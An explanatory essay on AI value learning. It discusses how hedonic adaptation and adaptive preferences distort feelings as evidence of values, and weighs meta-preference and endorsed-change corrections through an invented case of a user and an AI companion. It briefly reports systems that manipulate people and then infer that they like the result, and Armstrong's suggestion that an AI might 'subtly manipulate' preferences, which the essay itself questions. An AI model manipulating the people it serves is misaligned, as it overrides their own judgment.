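# Meta-preferences and endorsed-change tests as correctives for adapted feelings

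## Why feelings were proposed as evidence of values, and how adaptation distorts them

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment research in which a system infers what people want from evidence, usually their behaviour, so that nobody has to specify the goal by hand. Some researchers have proposed also using feelings, or expressions of feeling, such as regret, approval and contentment, as evidence of what a person values. But people get used to their circumstances. Someone who has lived with a loss for years may report no regret over it, and someone who got exactly what they wanted may report little pleasure in it, though their values may not have changed. The proposed corrections all add a judgment, from the person or someone else, about the feeling or how it arose. The main dispute is whether these judgments are more reliable than the feelings.

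### What behaviour leaves undecided

The standard method for learning goals from conduct is inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm observes someone's actions and searches for a reward function (a numerical score over situations and actions) that would make those actions the best available, or nearly the best. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this turns facts about what people do into instructions about what a system should pursue, and calls it the is-ought gap "presented as a modeling choice". The choice matters because people often make systematic mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods such as chocolate. Almost nobody thinks those digits determined how much they valued the chocolate. But a learner that sees only the payments has to infer both what people want and what mistakes they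 make in pursuing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the reward function, and $p$ is a "planner", which takes a reward function and turns it into a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner holds all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. Now define an opposite planner $-p$, which handles any reward function the way $p$ would handle its negative: $-p(R) = p(-R)$. It follows at once that

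$$-p(-R) = p(R).$$

A person who loves money and plans well acts exactly like a person who hates money and always chooses what they want least. More data about behavior would not help tell them apart, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given pair, and found that negating both halves adds almost nothing to the length. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest of all, such as a person who wants nothing and whose planner ignores rewards, or a person whose only goal is to do whatever they happen to do. They also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the sensible account of a human being is more complex than these. Even without that conjecture,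 the opposite pair undermines the remedy, because it is almost as simple as the original.

The paper's poker example is a less exotic case. Alice holds a full house and calls. Bob can beat her only with four tens, but he has been betting with great confidence. Perhaps Alice wants the money and thinks, based on the cards, that four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites.

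Recent work still needs an assumption about rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the learner is "no-regret", meaning that their average shortfall from the best course shrinks towards zero, an observer can recover the preferred action in each state but generally not how the other actions rank. Stronger guarantees require assuming more, for instance that people choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. The paper acknowledges that this assumption fits real people poorly, since it requires them to estimate values perfectly.

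### Regret as the tie-breaker

Yet people judge one another's goals and errors all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share normative assumptions: assumptions that behaviour cannot confirm, but that are needed to separate a person's values from their errors. Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions* puts forward a candidate, that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about reward. (Regret here is the ordinary human feeling, not the technical shortfall of the previous paragraph.)

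The post works through a small case. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword, $s$, or an iPhone, $i$. Afterwards they say either "I'm happy with my gift", $h$, or "I'm unhappy with my gift", $\sim h$. Their reward function has four parts:

$$R = \alpha R(s-i) + \beta R(h-\sim h) + \gamma R(h-\sim h \mid s) + \delta R(h-\sim h \mid i)$$

The constant $\alpha$ measures how much more the person wants the sword than the iPhone, and it can be negative. The other three measure how much they like saying the happy sentence $h$ in general ($\beta$), after a sword ($\gamma$) and after an iPhone ($\delta$). Suppose the person says $h$ after the sword and $\sim h$ after the iPhone. If they are fully rational, saying $h$ must have non-negative value after a sword ($\beta + \gamma \geq 0$) and non-positive value after an iPhone ($\beta + \delta \leq 0$), so $\gamma \geq -\beta \geq \delta$. If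 they are fully anti-rational, the inequalities flip. Neither assumption constrains $\alpha$, so the person could prefer the iPhone and still say $h$ after a sword because they like saying it then.

The regret assumption supplies the missing condition, $\alpha \geq 0$, which means that the person wanted the sword. It does not settle whether they are rational. They could still be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails to lie. To rule this out, Armstrong lets the person act to raise or lower the chance of getting a sword. If they repeatedly try to get it and then say they are glad to have it, the interpretation that they are competent at both acting and reporting becomes simpler than interpretations on which they fail at only one, so simplicity can now help choose between them.

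Armstrong says the assumption is "kinda" correct. A person who has just unwrapped a present in front of a beloved but formal relative will say they are happy whatever they feel, so the assumption needs a theory of when expressed regret is genuine. That theory may be complicated enough to cancel the gain in simplicity. A system that relied on regret alone might also try to minimise regret instead of giving people what they want. One commenter pointed out that if a person regretted every choice, their regret over any one of them would not be evidence of what they value. Armstrong suggests asking people meta-questions, such as whether the regret they expressed was likely to be genuine, but the system must then assume that their answers are accurate.

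The gap that matters most here is that the example doesn't specify when the person speaks. Suppose they answer a month later, and by then the recipient of the iPhone has grown fond of it. The happy sentence now follows both gifts, so the regret assumption no longer determines the sign of $\alpha$. The evidence no longer shows the preference for the sword, which an immediate answer would have revealed. Armstrong's post treats a normative assumption as part of the definition of a person's reward, not as a way of tracking a reward that exists independently. A system that asked late would therefore have no internal basis for detecting that it had missed anything.

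### How people get used to things

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a feeling when the circumstance that caused it persists. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, set out a widely used model of it. Each person has an adaptation level, $AL$, the amount of some good that feels neutral to them. It moves each day part of the way towards the amount, $X$, that they got the day before:

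$$AL_t = aX_{t-1} + (1-a)AL_{t-1}$$

The constant $a$ sets the speed of adaptation, and the feeling on day $t$ depends on the gap $X_t - AL_t$. Their example is a week of sales, with $a = 0.5$, for an encyclopedia salesman long used to selling three a day.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
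| Feeling | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A salesman is pleased with five sales on Tuesday but disappointed with five on Friday. By Sunday his disappointment has nearly gone, although his sales have not changed since Friday. An observer who inferred the value of five sales from his mood would conclude that it was positive on Tuesday and negative on Friday.

Adaptation dulls feelings about both losses and gains. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a prisoner who is at first miserable in a seven-foot cell and later finds it neutral. After adapting, the prisoner cares more than before about moving to a nine-foot cell, because small differences are now noticeable. So people's contentment with a situation is poor evidence that they don't care about improving it.

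How closely people follow the model depends on the circumstance. Most of the prison studies in Frederick and Loewenstein's review found considerable adjustment after a hard start, and some inmates found it difficult to leave solitary confinement. But among residents near a new highway, the share who said they would never adjust to the noise rose from 30 to 52 percent within a year. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) drew on a panel study that followed Germans for many years. Marriage made people happier only for a short time, while widows and widowers recovered almost completely after about eight years. In separate panel data, people certified as fully disabled reported life satisfaction 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level and adapted very little over the following years.

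*Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis that found a similar imbalance. Well-being showed lasting declines after divorce, unemployment and the loss of a spouse, while the gains from marriage and childbirth did not last. The evidence on marriage is mixed, since *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites research in which its effects did last. Still, pleasures generally seem to fade more reliably than pains. Some lasting losses stop hurting, but many never fully do, so it would be wrong to discount old feelings by the same amount for both the prisoner and the resident by the highway.

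In the cases so far the feeling changes, but sometimes the want itself does. An adaptive preference is one that has shifted to fit the options a person has. The standard illustration is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Similarly, an applicant rejected from the only nursing course in town might decide within a week that nursing never really appealed to her. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983, online edition 2016), used the fox against utilitarian theories that judge a choice by how well it satisfies people's wants. On such a theory, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks them sour. But he thinks them sour *because* he expects to go without, so his opinion can hardly justify the arrangement that produced it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant a non-conscious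 response to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have, rather than a deliberate effort to want less.

A person's rating can also change while the feeling stays the same. This happens through scale recalibration, a change in the internal standard a person uses to turn a feeling into a rating. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example in which a person with chronic pain rates it 7 out of 10, has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same pain 5. Health researchers treat this as a form of "response shift". *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* defines that term to also include changes in which parts of life matter most to a person and in what they understand by a phrase like "quality of life".

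Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, tried to measure recalibration in 171 people who had knee ligament surgery. The patients rated their knee from 0 to 100 before the operation. One and two years later, they rated it again and also rated how they now thought it had been before surgery. The two ratings of the knee before surgery differed by 3 to 18 points on average, depending on the measure. About three-quarters of the patients shifted by ten points or more on at least one measure, some upwards and some downwards.

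The method cannot distinguish patients who have changed their standard from patients who have forgotten how they felt. Frederick and Loewenstein warn that people's recollections of past feelings are often inaccurate and may reflect their theories about how they must have changed. Nonverbal measures help a little. In one study they describe, veterans with severe old injuries kept a finger in hot water for 58 seconds, compared with 27 for those with milder injuries, which suggests that more had changed than how they described pain. But the severely injured may simply have had different ideas about how much pain a person should tolerate.

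### Mara, and wanting to want

An invented case illustrates these problems together. Mara used to discuss personal matters with her friends. For the past month, she has talked every night with an AI companion chatbot instead. She now rates her contentment 7 out of 10 with the AI and 4 with her friends, and she has no regrets.

A system that trusted emotional signals would conclude that Mara values the AI's company more, and it might be right. But a month of instant, attentive replies could have raised her adaptation level, so that an ordinary evening with a distracted friend now falls short of it. If her friends had become hard to reach, she might have stopped wanting their company for that reason, like the fox with the grapes. Or perhaps the evenings feel the same as before and she now rates them more strictly. The 7 is also suspect because the novelty may not have worn off after only a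 month.

It also matters that the AI takes part in the change. Armstrong and Mindermann worried about advertising systems that manipulate people into buying a product and then infer from the purchases that people like it. Their formal test for such an override is whether the influence leads a person to act badly by the standard of the person's own reward function. To apply this test to Mara, a system would already need to know what she values, which is what it was trying to learn from her feelings.

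Mara's ratings leave out what she thinks of her own preference. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or feelings, and the lowest level is a second-order preference. The idea owes much to a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which a course page at Pomona College summarises. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who wants the drug, takes it, and wants not to want it. A "wanton" addict never considers which of his desires should move him, and a willing addict is delighted to be addicted. All three take the drug, so an observer could not tell them apart by their conduct. Frankfurt also separates wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor may want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, without wanting to take the drug.

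Three corrections either build on such judgments or look for a substitute. The first gives weight to meta-preferences, as Armstrong's later scheme for combining preferences does. If Mara wishes she still wanted her friends' company, that wish counts against the 7. The second, the endorsed-change test, counts a changed desire or feeling only if the person accepts the change or how it came about. Mara would have to accept what a month of nightly talks did to her. The third uses an unadapted standpoint, the judgment of someone who has not undergone the adaptation. This could be Mara as she was a month ago, Mara as she would be if she had never opened the app, or another person.

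## The view that meta-preferences should reweight feelings

People can accept a feeling, reject it, or accept only some of it. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with examples of fear in a 2019 research agenda. Most people fear touching a fire and don't want to lose that fear. Someone who is afraid of flying often does want to lose it. On a rollercoaster, people want some fear, but not so much that they refuse to get on. On the view he developed, a value learner should give a feeling more or less weight according to what the person who has it thinks of it.

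This view is attractive because the correction comes from the person. If a system gives less weight to Mara's contentment with the AI because she wishes she enjoyed those evenings less, it is following her judgment rather than its designers' opinion that chatbots are bad for people. The system also doesn't need a general rule about how fast feelings fade, which helps because the prisoner and the resident by the highway adapted so differently.

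The philosophical version of this view comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. On his account, the unwilling addict identifies with his wish to refrain and withdraws from the craving, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. A system that took his relief after each dose as evidence of what he values would favor the desire he is fighting. But Frankfurt was writing about free will, and it takes a further argument to show that a machine should satisfy a desire because it is more truly the person's own.

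### Armstrong's first model

Armstrong had posted an early version of the idea, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, by September 2016. He was interested in lapses that don't look like random error around a fixed goal. People put off tasks they would prefer to get on with, and hold prejudices they don't want. Addicts may want to stay addicted, though if they had never started they might have wanted never to start. A learner that assumes people know their own reward function can't tell whether to believe what such people do or what they say. Armstrong's model treats what behaviour appears to show as the person's real reward plus a bias:

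$$R_{\text{revealed}} = R + B$$

Behaviour alone can't separate reward from bias, so the model needs a normative assumption about $B$. Armstrong lets the person's higher-order preferences determine $B$ entirely, so something is a bias only if the person disowns it at some level. Their reward is what remains after subtracting what they disown.

In this model, someone who disowns nothing therefore has no biases. The willing addict's craving counts in full, and so does Mara's 7 if she never wishes it were lower. The model can correct for adaptation only in people who are uneasy about it.

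The words "at some level" are there because a second-order preference can itself be misguided. Armstrong retells a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry. Most people would rather not choose like that, because they have a meta-preference that the options they turn down should not affect what they pick. A guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy also violates this meta-preference, since the guest will choose a smaller slice if the host removes the largest. But on reflection, few people would call this a bias. Here a third-order preference favors politeness over the second-order preference for consistency. Armstrong allows only three levels of meta-preference, because with unlimited levels the result might not converge.

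He also gave higher levels strict priority over lower ones. He saw that a wish to procrastinate less shouldn't take priority if fulfilling it meant losing too much imagination, but he wasn't sure how to weigh one against the other.

### The 2019 agenda, step by step

By June 2019 Armstrong had an answer, in a research agenda that aims to produce a single utility function for one person at one time. It starts from *partial preferences*. A person forms one when she compares two situations in her own mental model, changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Mara has one if she imagines spending tonight with the AI, then imagines spending it with her friends, and finds the first better. These comparisons happen in her head, so the proof that behaviour cannot reveal preferences doesn't apply to them. Armstrong grants that calling them her preferences is still a normative assumption. Each partial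 preference is weighted by how strongly she feels it.

A person has very few of these comparisons in mind at any moment, so the system needs the ones she would make if prompted. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes prompts such as a friend's question, an email, or something on a television in the background, which she only has to think about, not answer. Each prompt must be short, and the first of its kind within, say, a week, so that earlier prompts haven't already changed her mind. It can raise something she has never considered, but it can't be a long argument that makes her a different person. Nobody could ask a real person all these questions, so the system has to estimate her reactions.

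Next, the system groups similar comparisons and extends them to new situations. This is difficult because it may be unclear, for example, whether a preference for the company of friends covers a software companion. Armstrong later worked on such problems under the name "concept extrapolation". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he remarked that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes several.

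The system then puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up by weight. *Synthesising divergent preferences* uses a scale on which the gap between the best and the worst a person could do is the same size for every preference. A commenter objected that two people with identical wants would then get different values if one of them was more capable. Armstrong admits that the scale has no particularly nice properties, but thinks its rivals have none either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a more basic objection to utility functions, which is that some values may be incommensurable and so have no common scale. Armstrong partly accommodates this for preferences about what kind of person to be. He considers combining them with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum, so that a lot of one good can't make up for the near absence of another. If Mara cares about being a good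 friend in this way, no amount of pleasure from the AI would compensate for dropping her friends.

Meta-preferences come in at the weights. An earlier post from 2018, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, has the algebra. In simplified form, the weight that a reward $R$ ends up with is

$$c(R) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_v w(v)\,e_v(R)\Big)$$

where $w(v)$ is how strongly the person holds a value $v$, and $e_v(R)$ is how far that value approves of the reward (positive) or disapproves of it (negative). The zero is there because disowning a want is different from wanting its opposite. Someone who says they aren't worried about their weight has not said that they want to be fat.

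In the 2019 version, each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it. The system combines the highest ones first and uses the result to adjust the next level down. This ordering determines which preferences may adjust which others, but not which prevail in a conflict. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

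Armstrong worked this through in *Full toy model for preference learning*, about a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot cares more about the cubes, and it has some odd preferences about where objects sit on the conveyor belt. He gives it two meta-preferences. The first, that only preferences involving the bins should matter, outweighs the conveyor-belt preferences and cancels them. The second, that eggs and cubes should be treated alike, has too little weight to make the egg and cube preferences equal, so it only narrows the gap between them.

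The agenda mentions hedonic adaptation once. People often want something because they imagine a lasting satisfaction that they wouldn't feel, and Armstrong counts that as a factual error in the want. So the system would correct Mara's hopes for next year's evenings with the AI, but leave her feelings after a month to her meta-preferences.

More recent work keeps the distinction between levels but not the rest of the theory. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises treating all human feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites a paper on recommender systems (software that chooses what to show people online) whose title says that solutions to preference manipulation "require knowledge of meta-preferences".

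### What happens to Mara's 7

Suppose Mara rates the AI's company 7 and her friends' company 4, but wishes she enjoyed the AI's company less. The system accounts for that wish by applying a multiplier to her rating of the AI. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers the 7 to 3.5, which puts her friends ahead, while 0.8 lowers it to 5.6, which keeps the AI ahead. The ranking therefore depends on whether her wish should reduce the rating by more or less than about 43 percent, and she has probably never had an opinion about that.

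The break-even point also depends on the scale. If the ratings had run from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the same feelings would be an 8 and a 5, and the break-even point would be 5/8. A multiplier of 0.6 leaves the AI ahead on the original scale but would put her friends ahead on this one. Multiplying ratings only makes sense if zero means no value at all, which isn't true of contentment ratings.

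Armstrong's partial preferences avoid this problem because they are comparisons, but discounting a comparison can never reverse it. Recorded this way, Mara's ratings amount to one preference for the AI over her friends, with a strength of 3. Halving that strength leaves her preferring the AI by 1.5, and removing the preference leaves her indifferent. She would prefer her friends only if some other preference favoured them, such as a wish to be someone they can rely on. I expect most people in Mara's position to have a preference like that, but the system would have to find it.

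Adaptive preferences are harder still, because the original desire may be gone. If the rejected nursing applicant now feels nothing for nursing, multiplying that feeling by any weight still gives nothing. Frankfurt similarly noticed that a person can't want a desire to move her to act unless she already has it; she can only wish she had it. Armstrong's 2018 formula handles this case better because it adds meta-preferences to direct desires, so a strong enough wish to want nursing would give nursing some weight even if the direct desire contributed none.

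Under strict priority, this arithmetic wouldn't matter. If Mara disowned her pleasure in the AI at all, the pleasure would count for nothing, and her friends would win even with a rating of 1. A passing embarrassment about talking to a machine would have the same effect as a settled conviction, which is a good reason to prefer weights. Armstrong prefers them out of caution. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, he says he is reluctant to discard any preference completely, since a weak one does little harm and most AI catastrophes involve goals that are too simple. A commenter replied that if even one of a thousand weak preferences had a glitch that made it enormous in some strange situation, the system would pursue that one. Armstrong agreed that keeping every preference isn't enough for safety, but still thought discarding them was a bad idea.

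### Why should the higher desire count for more?

The best-known objection is from the philosopher Gary Watson, who points out in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are just more desires. Adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special status. Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his cravings he acts on. Watson asks why someone couldn't also be a wanton about her second-order desires, having several and not caring which prevails.

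Frankfurt had already conceded much of this in a footnote, where he wrote that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions, and that these express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Irving Thalberg opens *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978) by asking what distinguishes desires that come from childhood conditioning, brainwashing or hypnosis from harmless ones. Second-order desires can also come from these sources. If Mara's parents taught her that only lonely people talk to machines, her wish to enjoy the AI less may be as much a product of conditioning as her enjoyment is.

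Weighting partly answers Watson, since it allows meta-preferences to be outweighed. But it still privileges them, because Mara's wish can lower the weight of her enjoyment but not the other way round. Armstrong again defends such choices by saying that he is defining a person's values, not discovering them, and he adds that the result only has to be adequate. That explains why the privilege isn't an error, but it doesn't give a reason to include it.

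Watson's own account gives a better reason. He thinks people usually start by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on, and then want the desire to do what they judged worthwhile to prevail. So Mara wishes she preferred her friends because she thinks friendship is worth her evenings, and her wish deserves weight as evidence of that judgment. It should get less weight if it doesn't reflect such a judgment. Watson describes someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it despite seeing no justification for staying married. The aversion comes with guilt and moral language, but it isn't one of that person's values. A system should therefore ask Mara why she wishes she enjoyed the AI less, and give her wish more weight if she answers "I'm losing touch with people I love" than if she answers "it's a bit embarrassing."

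People's sincere judgments about their own preferences may still be poor. Charlie Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, likes Armstrong's scheme more than most but says that further steps of meta-reasoning make him trust an AI less, because people often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented. Someone may sincerely endorse a simple moral rule and be horrified by what follows from it. Another commenter complained that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and if someone else decides, the correction no longer comes only from the person herself.

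### Levels without end

If Mara's wish can correct her enjoyment, a further wish can correct that wish, and so on. Frankfurt admits that the series has no theoretical limit, but he replies that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. He says the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so further questions don't arise. Watson calls this arbitrary, since stopping at one level doesn't explain why that level has authority.

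Later replies propose different ways to end the series. Rostbøll examines Frankfurt's more recent idea that a person is free when she is satisfied with harmony in her whole system of desires. Rostbøll argues that this may stop the regress, but that a person who is satisfied in this way looks very much like a wanton. This is a serious problem for adapted feelings, because adaptation tends to produce satisfaction with how things are. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, requires only a disposition to endorse, so nobody has to form an endless series of actual endorsements. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts "structural" replies like Frankfurt's with "procedural" ones from philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin and John Christman, which lead towards the endorsed-change test.

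A value learner has the more practical problem of when to stop asking. Suppose Mara disowns her pleasure in the AI, then disowns being so hard on herself, then distrusts her own leniency, and so on upwards. Under strict priority each wish cancels the one below it. Under weighting, let each wish cancel half of what the one below it would have done. Her 7 then becomes:

| Highest level consulted | Strict priority | Each level cancels half |
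|---|---|---|
| Second | 0 | 3.5 |
| Third | 7 | 5.25 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4.38 |
| Fifth | 7 | 4.81 |

With strict priority, the answer flips at each new level, so it depends entirely on where the system stops. With weights, the rating approaches 4.67, and the AI stays ahead of her friends from the third level onwards. Weighting makes the regress much less damaging, but it doesn't make the result right, because it is only an assumption that each level cancels half. If each level cancelled nine-tenths, the rating would settle at 3.68 and her friends would come out ahead.

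Ordering the levels also doesn't help with preferences that refer to themselves or to each other. Armstrong's 2018 method handles these loops by giving each value no influence over its own weight, then putting the values in order and letting each one adjust only the weights of those after it. It does this for every possible order and averages the results. Suppose Mara wants to be more disciplined about her pleasures, with weight 0.8, and also wants to stop policing herself, with weight 0.6, and each wish counts fully against the other. If discipline goes first, it keeps 0.8 and the other wish falls to zero. If the wish to stop policing herself goes first, it keeps 0.6 and discipline falls to 0.2. The averages are 0.5 for discipline and 0.3 for the other wish. The method always gives an answer, though Armstrong says there is no real insight in it.

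Armstrong has no comparable fix for people's dislike of being told what they want. If a system told Mara that she really preferred her friends, she might reject the conclusion simply because a machine had reached it. Armstrong suggests involving people in the construction and, if the result seemed safe enough, perhaps having the AI "subtly manipulate" the person's preferences towards it. A commenter asked why the system shouldn't just let people change their minds. Manipulation seems hard to reconcile with the view's main attraction, which was that nobody else corrects the person.

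### Questions that create their answers

Few people have a worked-out set of meta-preferences, so a system will often have to ask, and asking can create the preference. Armstrong recognised this danger in 2016 and proposed learning from data that the AI couldn't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year. But behaviour reveals only some meta-preferences. For the rest, the system would have to work out what the person would have endorsed if asked, which again depends on the choice of questions.

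His 2018 example is someone who has never thought about liposuction. They oppose it if the description they hear begins with lazy people cheating, and support it if the description begins with efficient people optimising. The wording of a question could sway Mara in the same way. She might answer yes to both "Do you ever wish you relied on the app less?" and "Are you glad to have found company that suits you?"

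In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone many times what they would pay for a small violin. The answers vary with the time of day and with whether the person is told, accurately, that the violin is handmade. He would use the person's meta-preferences to decide which answers represent them best. But the system has to learn those meta-preferences from hypothetical questions too, and they could vary in the same way. In practice, he adds, a questioner would get one or two answers before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted the rest. A commenter wondered whether the later answers were the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer.

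Armstrong said that one-step hypotheticals partly reveal hidden preferences and partly force people to make something up. He expects people's answers to contradict each other but not to be random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. That seems right but incomplete. If Mara says under both wordings that she relies on the app too much, her wish deserves more weight than if she says so only when the question suggests it. Armstrong also wants to exclude answers that the AI has steered, though he acknowledges he still needs an exact definition of undue influence.

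The timing of the question also matters. Watson notes that a desire can affect a person's judgment so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while she wants it. It would therefore be better to ask Mara at lunchtime than during a conversation with the AI. Armstrong's 2018 method uses a longer timescale, giving each value the weight it is likely to have later. If a dieter is proud of her discipline now but will soon give up and accept her foibles, her desire to be slim gets little weight. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also tests a course of events by whether the person supports it given her preferences at the end. For Mara, that would mean asking after the month with the AI, when her meta-preferences may have adapted along with her feelings.

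## The view that a feeling counts only if its owner accepts how it was formed

If Mara is content after her month with the AI and glad to be content, her meta-preferences give no reason to lower her 7. The endorsed-change test depends instead on whether she accepts how she came to feel this way.

It isn't obvious why the history should matter if she heartily endorses the feeling now. The philosopher John Christman gives a case where it seems to. A woman has devoted herself to revolutionary activities. Then a suppressed memory returns: kidnappers once tortured her, and that is the only reason she is still devoted to the cause. Before the discovery she might have endorsed her politics at every level of reflection. But Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, argues that if she would disavow her politics on learning where they came from, her autonomy is in question.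 (Autonomy here means governing one's life by desires and values that are one's own.)

*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues by elimination that a preference can be faulty because of how it formed. People sometimes consent to a bad arrangement because of a genuine preference, such as strong altruism, that could be admirable if it had formed differently. If the preference is genuine and its content is not at fault, the fault must lie in its history. Outside influence alone can't be the fault, since everyone's preferences come partly from outside. Defenders of the view therefore have to specify which histories are bad, and they disagree about that.

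They also wrote mainly about desires. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended his account to values, character traits and many other psychological states, presumably including contentment. But his subject was self-government rather than evidence of what people value.

### The fox and the Buddhist

In *Sour grapes*, Elster argues that it matters whether people adapt their desires on purpose. The fox's desire changes without his awareness. A Stoic or a Buddhist may also come to want only what is available, but does so deliberately, in order to have desires that fit the world, which Elster calls character planning. The rejected nursing applicant is like the fox. She would have been planning her character if she had admitted that she still wanted to be a nurse and then tried to become interested in a laboratory course with a free place. Elster warns that such planning has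 limits, and Mara probably can't make herself enjoy her friends' company by deciding to.

Elster's contrast between the fox's adaptation and deliberate planning is hard to state exactly. Colburn (2011) rejects three readings of it in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. Elster calls the fox's adaptation "purely causal", but deliberate planning has causes too. He also calls it unconscious, but so is getting hungry, and hunger doesn't make a desire for food suspect. Finally, he says that drives shape the fox's preferences, while meta-preferences shape the planner's. Colburn responds with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to want to be obedient, and who therefore unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A meta-preference shapes her preferences, but it may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

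Luc Bovens proposed judging preferences by whether they fit together rather than by how they were formed. His *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the idea, the fox lowers his opinion of particular grapes without rethinking what makes grapes good, whereas a planner can revise her reasons as well. A value learner could check for coherence without knowing any history, but a thorough manipulator can produce coherence too. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) had already made this objection to a similar theory, noting that conditioning can make even an entire life coherent.

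### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn's own account says that a person decides for herself what is valuable when she meets two conditions:

- **Endorsement:** she is disposed, if she reflects on what is worth pursuing, to judge some such things valuable.
- **Independence:** her reflection is, or would be, free from factors that limit how far she is deciding for herself.

Independence is vague, so Colburn adds that a person is independent only if no covert influence explains her commitments. An influence is covert if it explains a commitment only as long as she doesn't know about the influence. It isn't covert merely because she hasn't noticed it.

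His main example comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame ice-cream adverts during a film, and in the interval the audience wants ice cream. They think they want it because it is nice. If someone tells them about the adverts, they may find their own reasons for wanting it, or they may disown the desire. Either way, the hidden frames are no longer the whole explanation. Likewise, the fox can't keep believing the grapes are sour if he knows he believes it only because he can't reach them. Character planning passes the test because the planner knows what she is doing.

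Crisp also suggests checking an influence by imagining it stated openly. A cosmetics advert may work by linking the brand to an unconscious desire for adventure, but it would be laughable if it asked people whether they had a sense of adventure and told them to buy the brand if so.

Colburn (2015) proposes in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go well only if the preference is authentic, and that a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation. A value learner could apply this by ignoring any preference with one.

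Colburn's condition rules out sour grapes but not most fading feelings, because hedonic adaptation, though it often goes unnoticed, doesn't need to be hidden to work. The encyclopedia salesman could learn the formula for his adaptation level and still be disappointed with five sales on Friday. His past sales would explain the disappointment just as well once he knew their effect.

### Christman's test

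Christman's first version, from 1991, focused on resistance and set three conditions for a person to be autonomous relative to a desire. Mele (1993) quotes them in *History and Personal Autonomy*. The first is that she did not resist the desire's development when attending to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. The second is that factors that inhibit self-reflection do not explain this lack of resistance. The third is that the reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

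He later dropped the requirement about resistance. Someone may think that her parents were too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. What matters in the later version is her attitude to the trait, given its history, and not her attitude to the history itself. By 2009 he had five conditions, which Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, reproduces. They concern a person's basic organising values and commitments, and run roughly as follows:

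1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the characteristic.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. She is to imagine reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of how it arose.
4. After that reflection she would not be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
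5. Nothing distorts the reflection.

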